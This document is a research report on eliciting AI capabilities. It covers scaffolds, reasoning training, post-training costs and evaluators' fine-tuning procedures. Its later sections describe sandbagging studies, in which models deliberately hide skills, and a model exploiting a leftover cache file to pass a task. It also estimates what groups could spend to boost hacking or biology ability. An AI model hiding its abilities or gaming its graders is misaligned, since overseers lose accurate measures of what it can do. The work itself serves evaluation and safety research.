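By 2026, companies were selling elaborate scaffolds tuned to their own models. Anthropic had Claude Code, which can start additional agents to search a codebase or plan the next steps, and OpenAI had Codex. Both use long, detailed prompts. METR's general-purpose scaffolds were simpler, so some people suspected that METR was underestimating the models.

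In February 2026, METR measured two models' time horizons with different scaffolds, the software that runs a model as an agent. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 with Codex and with Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions and rates them.

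To see how much the results depended on the choice of tasks, METR repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, which is close to chance. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

One likely reason is that the companies built these products for people who check in on the work, while METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes made a plan, discovered at the last step that it had led to a poor solution, and submitted it anyway. METR thought that small changes to the prompts might help moderately. It also said that a version of GPT-5 made for Codex might do better, though it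 doubted that the time horizon would more than double.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) reported a rather different result. It compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One was ReAct, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

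That 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 6 points.

The comparison with ReAct also has a serious flaw, which Starace acknowledges. ReAct had different tools, with a web browser in place of a search tool and no text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools and helped Opus 4.7 by similar amounts. Much of the 28 points could therefore have come from the tools. The scaffold's structure clearly mattered in at least one case, since the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse on the easier questions when it had to plan everything first. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money. A scaffold that makes a model plan and check its work probably adds less when the model already does so in its own reasoning.

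Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. This was true among Anthropic's models on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus 4.7 had the largest gap of all. So evaluators can't assume that the choice of scaffold will stop mattering as models improve.

The two studies are compatible. METR compared scaffolds that all worked reasonably well, on the kind of software task that developers train for intensively, while Starace's comparison included a poor match between model, tools and task. Together, the results suggest that a bad setup can hide a lot of ability, but that moving from a good setup to a more elaborate one often adds little. In 2024, METR also found that two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than its own simple scaffold with the same model. Evaluators can catch bad scaffolds with little effort by testing a few different ones.

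### The surprise of reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, about six months after METR's March 2024 results, which might have led readers to expect only modest gains from later work on a well-trained model. OpenAI had fine-tuned o1 on examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning to make it better at working through a problem before answering.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimated how much extra pretraining compute would have matched the gains from reasoning training. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models and estimated that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on a test of difficult science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, including Anthropic's, the gain was equivalent to multiplying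 pretraining compute by between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute.

The improvement was especially visible in competitive programming, where an early reasoning model reached the 62nd percentile of human competitors, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o, according to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*.

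Some of the gain came from letting the model think for longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could roughly separate this effect from that of training. It attributed about half the gain to each. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributes a factor of about 3.2, because the two multiply. But extended thinking required the model to produce 10 to 20 times as much text.

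These estimates depend on guesses about which model the developer started from. Epoch AI assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, but the developers haven't published enough to confirm such pairings. The gains also varied by task. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken were among the tasks that benefited least, while mathematics benefited a great deal, probably because a program can check the answers.

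Even so, this is the best evidence against assuming that a competent test will reveal nearly everything. An evaluator who tested GPT-4o in mid-2024 with excellent prompts and scaffolds would have missed the half of the gain that came from training. They would probably have missed much of the other half too, because GPT-4o had not learned to use long reasoning well. METR's experiments could not have revealed the gain either, since OpenAI's interface did not offer reinforcement learning.

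At first, only OpenAI could use the new method. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, and anyone could then fine-tune an older open model on R1's reasoning. The distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested was made this way. Models that developers had tested and released before the method was public therefore gained from it too.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that the company's models from GPT-4o in April 2024 until December 2025 were built on one base model, according to Aaron Scher, a governance researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If that is accurate, 20 months of progress, including the arrival of reasoning models, came mostly from work after pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* similarly says that OpenAI made GPT-5 by giving a smaller model more post-training than GPT-4.5 had.

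### The dispute over what remains

In 2025, safety researchers argued online about whether current models still had a large "overhang", meaning ability that nobody had yet drawn out. Those who thought so pointed out that companies move on to the next model long before they have fully explored the current one. People were still discovering what GPT-3 could do long after its release. Like Redwood Research, they expected engineers to keep inventing better methods for drawing out ability for years. They thought it proved little that no one could name those methods yet, because few people in 2022 could have named the ones that worked in 2025.

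The sceptics replied that reinforcement learning had already made many of the easy gains, so the overhang had probably shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4. When current models failed at difficult coding problems, they often seemed to lack understanding, and a scaffold would not supply it. Spending far more compute on each answer might give models abilities that would otherwise arrive 6 to 12 months later, but it would cost much more.

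The sceptics also suggested a way to put a rough limit on the overhang. Models do best on tasks that developers have trained them on heavily, such as coding with automatic tests. An evaluator can measure a model on those tasks, then assume that better elicitation could make it equally good at messier work. This is useful for evaluating automated AI research, much of which resembles coding, but it can't account for a new training method that improves coding itself, as reasoning training did. It is also harder to apply to biology, because nobody knows what level of laboratory skill corresponds to a given level of coding skill. One researcher who doubted that the overhang was growing still thought that a decent amount of effort might make models much more helpful with biological weapons, and that open models could be more dangerous than they seemed.

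Another sceptic proposed asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match today's if people got the most out of them. Brockman's account suggests that a base model from early 2024 could do so after 20 months of work by OpenAI. METR's 2024 results suggest that a small outside team with limited access could not bring an older model that far. The two sides therefore disagree less about the models than it first appears. Much of the dispute is about whose efforts to count, which depends on what post-training now costs and who can pay for it.

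Scher agrees with Barnett and Thiergart that nobody can set an upper limit on what today's models could do. His example is the claim that a strong team, given four years and a tenth of the compute used in pretraining, could get the best current models to automate 95% of today's AI research tasks. He thinks most people who worry about AI risk would reject this claim but that nobody could disprove it. Researchers spent years working on older models such as BERT, a language model from 2018, and came to understand fairly well what they could do. Companies now replace their best models every few months, and hardly anyone keeps working on the old ones.

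One reply to Scher is that evaluators could learn a good deal by combining serious effort on particular tasks with past trends. That seems right for a rough estimate, but the trends are becoming harder to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that by early 2026 models were nearing the limit of what METR's time-horizon tasks could measure. When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the results can't set an upper limit even on what the model can do now, before any later enhancements.

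Lifland and colleagues proposed a more direct test in 2024. Researchers would keep one base model fixed, add enhancements in the order people invented them, and test the model after each addition, ideally on tasks close to the dangerous ones. METR's work with GPT-4 was similar, but it covered only about a year of improvements and ended before reasoning training arrived. Repeating it on an open model from 2023 or 2024 with the methods of 2026 would show how much improvement an evaluator at the time would have needed to allow for.

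## How much is now spent on post-training, and who could match it?

OpenAI kept improving its flagship models for well over a year without replacing the base model. Whether anyone else could do the same with a downloaded model depends partly on computing power and partly on having people to write the tasks it trains on. Spending on both has grown enormously since late 2024. AI companies publish little about this spending, so most figures come from trade analysts, vendors and the press.

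### Computing power

Before September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI illustrates this with $200 million spent on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more useful, and it was cheap to expand because it started so small. Tripling a $2 million post-training budget adds $4 million to a $202 million project, while tripling it after it has reached $200 million adds $400 million. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this kind of compute could grow tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. In September 2025, Epoch AI didn't expect such growth to last much more than another year.

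Some developers scaled up post-training far more slowly. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026), Kourabi and Patel estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was using about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. They put the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at under 5% when it launched.

The clearest cases of post-training that exceeds pretraining in compute come from Cursor. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold, and that post-training then used more compute than the base model's pretraining. A Cursor vice president attributed about a quarter of Composer 2's compute to the Kimi base and the rest to Cursor's own training, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. *Model Drop* (2026) and BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* both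 report that Cursor's share rose to 85% for Composer 2.5.

| Model | Later training compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Typical model before September 2024 | About 1% | Outside estimate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch | Under 5% | Trade estimate |
| Qwen models, January 2026 | About 5% | Trade estimate |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Developer's statement |
| Composer 2, March 2026 | About 300% | Press report of an executive's statement |
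| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | About 570% | Press reports of the developer's figures |

The Composer 1.5 figure is the clearest, but the announcement doesn't name the base model, and a small model's pretraining compute is easy to exceed. The figures for Composer 2 and 2.5 include continued pretraining on code, so post-training alone accounts for less. There appears to be no public estimate of how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google divide compute between pretraining and post-training for a flagship model of late 2026.

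Post-training can make up a large share of a model's training and still cost a modest amount. Synopticon Research unofficially estimates that training Kimi K2.5, the base model, cost about $8.8 million, and that Cursor's additional training for Composer 2 cost $26 million to $35 million. By that estimate, Cursor's 85% share of Composer 2.5 would have cost about $50 million if the $8.8 million covers everything that went into the base model. If it leaves out the earlier Kimi K2, which accounts for half of the base model's share, the figure would be about $100 million.

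These sums cover only final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about 10% of it on the final runs of released models. Over roughly a year, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million (about 23% of it on final runs) and $216 million (about 12%), respectively. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

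A follower who already knows which methods work could skip many of those experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, as does Anthropic's report that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, so it is unclear how much followers save.

### Why the tasks cost so much

Extra compute for reinforcement learning is mostly wasted if the model doesn't have good tasks to train on. A task consists of an instruction and a grader that scores the result. The model attempts it in an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a code repository with the tools to run it. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, give the example of turning raw sales data into a table of revenue by region. The environment supplies the spreadsheet and the data, and the grader compares the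 model's table with a correct one.

Engineers can build the spreadsheet for a task, but an expert has to decide what makes the task realistic, write the correct answer and specify what earns credit. AI companies hire finance professionals, doctors and lawyers for this. When no program can check an answer, another model can grade it against criteria that experts have written. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) reports that OpenAI needed more than 260 physicians to write the criteria for one health benchmark.

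The grader also has to withstand a model that finds shortcuts. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted software feature. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Flawed graders can go unnoticed for a long time. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, states that OpenAI stopped using the well-known coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified after an audit of 138 problems found real faults in 59.4% of them.

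A developer also has to keep buying harder tasks as its model improves, because the old ones become too easy to be useful. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed on at least 2% or 3% of its attempts at a task, and one person suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. According to the interviewees, finding experts is easier than managing them and checking that they haven't just used a language model.

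Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a product like Slack can cost about $300,000. Sellers charge four or five times as much for exclusive rights.

A count of FLOP includes none of this labour. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a training run uses $480 of compute per task, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. Suppose a developer trains a model once on 1,000 such tasks. The tasks would cost $200,000 at $200 each, or $2 million at $2,000 each. The compute would cost $480,000 either way, even if the model learned far more from the expensive tasks.

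Mechanize sells tasks, so it has an interest in arguing that developers should pay more for them, but its reasoning is sensible. It expects a developer to reuse each task about five times, which brings the compute cost to $2,400 per task. Saving a few hundred dollars on a task would make little sense if it meant wasting that much compute.

Estimates of Anthropic's spending on environments differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that the company had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts its spending with coding and computer-use vendors at tens of millions of dollars a year. The first figure is a plan and the second covers only some vendors, so both may be right. Even $1 billion is small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2026.

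Vendors' revenue gives a firmer idea of the scale of spending. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI companies, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) relays these figures from The Information and adds that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. That is roughly $410 million for expert labour in six months through a single vendor, though some of it paid for evaluating models rather than training them.

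### Narrow or broad skill

If post-training improved a model only on the kinds of tasks its developer had bought, its benchmark scores could rise without it becoming more dangerous, and an attacker would have to pay for each dangerous skill separately. If the gains spread to related skills, ordinary commercial training could make a model more dangerous without anyone intending it.

*How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, makes a good case that the gains could be narrow. During 2025, the best models' time horizons were between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. Most of these were hacking competitions or machine-learning problems. METR had published descriptions of its tasks, so a developer could generate similar ones or buy them from a company like Mercor. Solving one or two more of the 14 would noticeably lengthen the measured time horizon. The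 essay doesn't accuse developers of training for the test, and they had commercial reasons to want the same skills.

METR's staff accepted part of this. A co-author of METR's original paper agreed that the small number and limited range of tasks are among the main reasons people read too much into the results. But another researcher showed that the exponential trend still holds when the curve is fitted in a different way.

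The same argument makes low scores less reassuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. It solved none of the six that take two to four hours, most of which were hacking competitions. The essay's explanation is that Anthropic may have avoided training on hacking. If so, the zero partly reflected Anthropic's choice of what to train on, and another company could have trained its model on hacking.

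However, adding a skill through post-training is harder than the essay suggests. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a few hundred hacking challenges, its score barely changed, largely because the model's main weaknesses were general.

The best-known evidence for broad gains is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a step change. It could find complex flaws, turn them into building blocks for an attack, and combine those into a complete attack. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model independently and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when told to. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

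Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train the model to do this and that the skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the newsletter The Batch, goes further, reporting that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all. But a large collection of ordinary coding tasks would include many about finding and fixing bugs, and some of those bugs would be security flaws.

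Only Anthropic can check what was in the training data, since outside tests can confirm the skill but not where it came from. The account also doesn't separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining, and much of Mythos Preview's ability may come from pretraining. Coding is also unusually close to hacking, because someone who can fix a flaw already understands most of what an attacker needs to know. It would be much more surprising if training on code taught a model to troubleshoot a virus culture.

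The results for gpt-oss and Mythos Preview are consistent if hacking depends mostly on broad competence, meaning the ability to understand code, use tools and keep going through a long task. Training on a few hundred hacking challenges can't teach that, but a very large programme of general training can. Big gains would then be expensive when the starting model is weak and much cheaper when it already has broad competence. The open models of late 2026 may already have it.

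Biology may not stay separate for long either. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic has been buying more biology training data, and Barber and Denain mention its partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists.

### What different groups could afford

The leading laboratories can afford large further gains from post-training. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder. The laboratories' advantage is probably greatest in automated AI research, because their own staff are the experts who can write and grade the tasks.

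A large state could afford it too. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, from EconoTimes, cites a Forbes estimate that the six biggest Chinese AI laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. That sum covers much more than environments, and it is small compared with a military budget. A state also employs weapons scientists and hackers who could write tasks that no vendor would sell. It would still need people who can run large-scale reinforcement learning, and money doesn't guarantee good data. 硅星人 describes Chinese developers who tested the data they had bought, found it a mess and blacklisted the suppliers.

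Cursor is the best example of what a well-funded company can do. Its model, Composer 2.5, scored 63 on an independent index of coding ability, against 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor got that close to the leaders starting from weights that anyone could download. But it had resources that most companies lack, including records of how programmers use its product. It also trained the model inside its own scaffold, which may account for some of the score.

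Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), generalises from cases like this in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, claiming that companies can post-train a capable open model with a fraction of the resources that leading laboratories use. Foody sells data for such post-training, but Cursor's results support the claim for coding.

If Mechanize's estimate of compute costs is right, a small group with $100,000 could buy and train once on only about 40 tasks at $2,000 each, or about 150 at $200 each. Running an open model on rented chips may be much cheaper than Mechanize assumes, but even if compute were free, the money would buy only 50 to 500 tasks. Vendors would also probably notice a customer who wanted tasks about weapons.

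The group could avoid much of that cost in domains where software can both create the tasks and check the answers. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that automatically filtered 450,000 code changes from GitHub down to 21,336 usable tasks. Buying that many tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would cost $4 million to $43 million. Cursor similarly used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

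As with code, a program can often confirm that a hacking attempt worked. No program can check a laboratory protocol that way, so a small group would find it much harder to teach a model biology than hacking.

The cheapest way for a small group to get a more capable model is often to wait for someone else to release one. According to Amazon's figures, two open-weight models from 2026 already beat OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra on one software engineering benchmark, though they remain far behind it on scientific work. A group that waits for the next strong release gets many millions of dollars' worth of post-training for free, and probably gains more than it could by training an older model itself.

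The developer, its closest rivals and a few states could realistically achieve a large further gain in any of the three dangerous domains, although in biology they would need to find enough experts. A company with tens of millions of dollars could probably do so in hacking if it started from a strong open model. A small group can remove refusals and draw out latent skills, but it is unlikely to teach a model much new biology. These limits apply only to what each group could do alone. If a company or a state publishes the weights of a model it has improved, anyone can download that model.

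## Can evaluators' own training reveal what later training would?

The developer can usually improve a model after release more than anyone else can, so one way to find out what later training would add is to do some of it before release. Evaluators fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, or on a harmless task that needs the same skills, then test it. This lets them measure the elicitation gap instead of guessing it, at least for the kind and amount of training they tried. OpenAI did this on a large scale with gpt-oss.

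METR (2024) gives another reason for testing an improved version of the model, besides the chance that other people will improve it later. Outside evaluators may suspect that the developer adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test. Such an adjustment is harder to get away with if the evaluators train the model themselves.

### A careful procedure

Evaluators need to set aside tasks for the final score before they start. They will try many prompts, tools and training runs on the other tasks and keep whatever works best, and some of it will work only because it happens to suit those tasks. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, describes breaking this rule as one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five tasks to explore by hand, 70–80%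 of tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. The guidance is mainly about prompts and settings, but the rule matters even more for fine-tuning, because a model can memorise what it trains on.

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and they work badly when tasks are scarce, as they often are in dangerous domains. An evaluator with 40 tasks might hold back ten. A model with a true success rate of 30% has about a 15% chance of solving at most one of them, which could lead the evaluator to conclude wrongly that the training had failed.

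The next step is basic elicitation. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* tells researchers to establish a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results, and run a small pilot. The techniques it lists are prompts, tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts, none of which changes the model's weights. METR says evaluators should go further and at least fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. It says they should also give the model a command line, room to reason, and a way to manage tasks that exceed its context window.

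Evaluators then read through the failed attempts and sort them by how easily more work would fix them. METR distinguishes three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | While developing | In the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits an answer without checking it, though it has plenty of budget left | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it with training or better tools | Leave it as a failure |
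| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Fix it, or decide to correct it by hand | Leave it as a failure, unless the evaluators chose to correct it by hand |

A bad habit counts as spurious if it keeps recurring in the same direction and an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it. Evaluators keep working until they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with the other major types. They can also stop once they have dealt with the five most important causes of failure and new ones keep appearing.

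How evaluators sort the failures can change the score a lot. Suppose a model solves 10 of 50 test tasks, and the evaluators judge 12 of the 40 failures to be spurious. If they count those 12 as successes, the score rises from 20% to 44%. If they instead fix the problems and rerun the 12 tasks, and half succeed, it rises to 32%. METR's *Resources* acknowledges that the procedure can overestimate or underestimate a model if evaluators misclassify failures.

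METR described its guidelines as reasoned guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation with them or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as expected. The gpt-oss results give some reason to doubt that they do. METR lists giving up too early among the failures that are easy to fix, at least for a given kind of task, but OpenAI's hacking agent still gave up too early after training on hundreds of challenges.

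Before reporting a score, evaluators look for signs that something went wrong. If the model scores much higher on the development tasks than on the test tasks, that suggests they tuned it too closely to the development tasks. If the score falls after they exclude or rerun attempts, that suggests somebody is gaming the evaluation, because those corrections are meant to remove unfair failures and should raise the score.

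The report should explain each failed attempt, and an outside reviewer can check the explanations against the transcripts. The evaluators should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team could try 100 ideas and find one that works, but METR suggests asking another team to try. Both NAAIMES and the AI Security Institute also want a record of what didn't work. A low score after 20 different training runs is much better evidence of inability than a low score after one.

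### Tests on models with a hidden skill

Researchers can check whether elicitation works by trying it on models with a deliberately hidden skill. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* did this in 2024 with models of about 7 billion parameters. Each model imitated a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password, and the researchers tried to recover the hidden skill without it.

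Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. In coding and mathematics, where answers are long, a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because a single-letter answer carries so little information.

Poor demonstrations worked much less well. When a weaker model wrote the solutions, the locked model did better than that model but often stayed far below its own true ability, however many examples it saw. The researchers pointed out that this weakened an evaluation from earlier that year, in which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an older Claude model.

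They also tried reinforcement learning, without demonstrations of the full skill. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds, each time writing 640 solutions and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden skill in coding and in explaining programming mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that produced few correct solutions to reward.

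The models in these experiments learned to hide their skills through fine-tuning, and hiding learned this way may be unusually easy to undo. In a toy experiment, much smaller models learned to hide a skill from the start of training. Recovering it took two to four times as much data, though still only a small number of examples.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which hid skills by imitating a smaller model. The other three hid nothing but were designed to mislead the auditors. Two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, and the third was a small model padded to look like a larger one. The auditors first had 160 person-hours to identify the two models that hid skills, without training any of the five. They classified only one model correctly, and the one they recommended for deployment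 was hiding skills on several tests.

In a second phase, the auditors could fine-tune the models on demonstrations from a stronger model. They then classified two of the five models correctly, though they ran out of time to train on every task. Further work after the game showed that training on a single correct demonstration of a test recovered both models' full hidden performance on that test.

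The same training also improved models that weren't hiding anything. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions. One of the two hiding models gained about 35 points on hacking exercises, although the password raised its score by only 13. These improvements made it hard for the auditors to tell which models were hiding skills. That difficulty matters less to an evaluator who wants to know how capable the model could become, since someone else could get the extra 22 points too. But the gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the auditors picked the stage of training that scored best on the test itself.

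Two other results are less encouraging. The model that hid only its hacking skill did not improve on the hacking exercises after training on other tasks. Training on a harmless substitute can therefore fail to bring out a dangerous skill, even when training on the dangerous task itself would do so easily. Training the models not to refuse also recovered no hidden performance, and it lowered most scores. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies, including one by Hofstätter and colleagues in 2025, had recovered locked skills this way, often with training data much closer to the test.

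### Recovering a skill and teaching one

These experiments are good evidence that a little well-chosen training brings out a skill that a model already has. They are much weaker evidence about skills that the model lacks. The password-locked models paper notes that its method checks whether elicitation finds what a prompt could have unlocked, while fine-tuning and tools can expand what a model can do.

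A better test would check whether a brief effort by evaluators would have predicted the improvement that other people later made to a model. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, come close to this, although they aimed to compare models more fairly. They briefly trained each model before testing it, first on one problem with a known answer and then on the test questions without the answers. In the second stage, they rewarded the model when its answer matched the most common one among its own attempts.

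Other researchers had fine-tuned Qwen's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in various ways, and their versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points. The gap almost disappeared once every model, including the base, had received the brief training. The same training raised a small Llama model's score on a mathematics test from 0.6% to 40.5%, while another team's fine-tuned version had scored 50.0%. An evaluator using the brief training would have found about four-fifths of that team's gain.

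Wang and Heckel trained some models on half the test questions and tested them on the other half, to check that the models weren't just adapting to particular questions. The scores on the two halves were very similar.

The brief training did not close the gap with models distilled from DeepSeek R1, a much stronger teacher that the evaluator's own training didn't use. The results also come from small models on mathematics, and the later projects used methods fairly similar to the evaluator's. When the later method is new, as reasoning training was in 2024, the evaluator's own training could miss most of the gain.

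### When a score becomes an upper bound

Redwood Research sets out what must be true for a model's score after fine-tuning to be an upper limit on what it can do. The argument applies to a fixed model in fixed conditions, so the limit covers only what the model can already do. To set a limit that also covers what other people might teach it, evaluators would have to match those people's labour, data and methods.

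Three conditions have to hold:

- If something holds the model back on the test tasks, it also holds the model back on the training tasks.
- The training penalises the resulting poor performance.
- The penalty is enough to remove the problem.

The first condition can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five of them and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is an even chance that the evaluator never trains on that task. The evaluator may also deliberately make the training tasks different from the test tasks, to avoid teaching the model the answers. But the more they differ, the more likely training is to miss the underperformance, as it did with the model that hid only its hacking skill.

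The second condition fails when the people who write or grade the answers are worse at the task than the model could be, as happened with the weak demonstrations in the password experiments. It can also fail when the model works best in a way no human would. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do, so training them to work like the experts might make them worse. Reinforcement learning lets a model find its own approach, but only if it happens to try a good one.

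The third condition is the most technical. A few expensive demonstrations may not be enough to change the model's behaviour. A problem that affects one task in a thousand barely changes the average loss, so training does little to correct it. Some future models may also learn skills during a long task in ways that ordinary fine-tuning can't reproduce. A model might not cooperate with the training, for instance by avoiding the attempts that would earn a reward.

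Evaluators can save effort by prompting a helpful-only model instead, since one such model can be used for many tests. To treat its score as an upper limit, they have to list the reasons it might still underperform, and argue that the helpfulness training removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely. Such training plausibly removes a general reluctance to cause harm if it includes some dangerous requests, because that reluctance would show up on many kinds of request.

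Training a model not to refuse could easily leave a narrow problem in place, as Taylor and colleagues found with their models. Even without such a problem, a helpful-only model has had no extra practice at the dangerous task. An evaluator can learn a good deal from its score about what people could do by only prompting the model, but much less about what they could do by training it.

### Practical objections

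Training a model takes much longer than testing it, though computing is probably not the main obstacle. Wang and Heckel timed both for a very small model on school mathematics. Testing it directly took 19 minutes. Their brief reinforcement learning brought the total to about two hours, or 6.6 times as long, and conventional fine-tuning brought it to more than ten hours, or 32 times as long. A developer that has just paid to train the model can afford even a 32-fold increase.

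Labour is harder to find. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could carry out its procedure within a month, but companies replace their best models every few months and update them in between. A developer could save the full procedure for major new models and run a shorter one after each update. Outside evaluators also need the company to let them fine-tune the model.

Finding good training data may be an even bigger problem. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four mathematics data sets, and its score on the same test varied by more than 16 points depending on the data set. Dangerous domains have far less public data than mathematics, so a model might score low simply because the evaluator's examples were poor.

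Demonstrations have other limits. Taylor and colleagues warn that examples written by one model could disrupt another model's reasoning style. For open-ended work such as research, it may be impossible for anyone to write a good demonstration.

Reinforcement learning needs fewer examples, but the model's attempts still have to be judged. Wang and Heckel's method avoids most of that work by rewarding agreement among the model's own answers. On a set of clinical cases that came with no training data, it raised a small model's score from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. When Wang and Heckel left out the one problem with a known answer, another model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. The method doesn't suit code, where two correct programs can look very different, and laboratory protocols probably have the same problem. If the model lacks the skill, its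 most common answer may be wrong, and the training would reinforce the mistake.

Another objection is that successful training creates a more dangerous model, along with the data that made it dangerous. It is weak when the developer plans to publish the weights, because anyone could then do the same training, and it is better to know the result beforehand. It is stronger for a closed model, because the trained copy would be more valuable to a thief than the original. Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping the copy on isolated computers, deleting it afterwards, and publishing the outcome without the training data. They can also train on harmless tasks, such as correcting ordinary laboratory protocols, but then they have to show that the gains would carry over to dangerous tasks.

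The last objection is that enough training on the subject of a test will raise almost any score. Taylor and colleagues saw an extreme case with noughts and crosses. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could succeed every time by copying the moves in one demonstration. Most models reached nearly 100% without necessarily getting better at the game.

Evaluators can guard against this by making the final tasks different enough that memorised answers don't help. They can also give the same training to an older model known to be harmless. METR recommends running the whole procedure on a reference model to check that the score is reasonable. If the older model also crosses the danger threshold after the training, the test probably measures familiarity with the questions rather than the ability to do harm.

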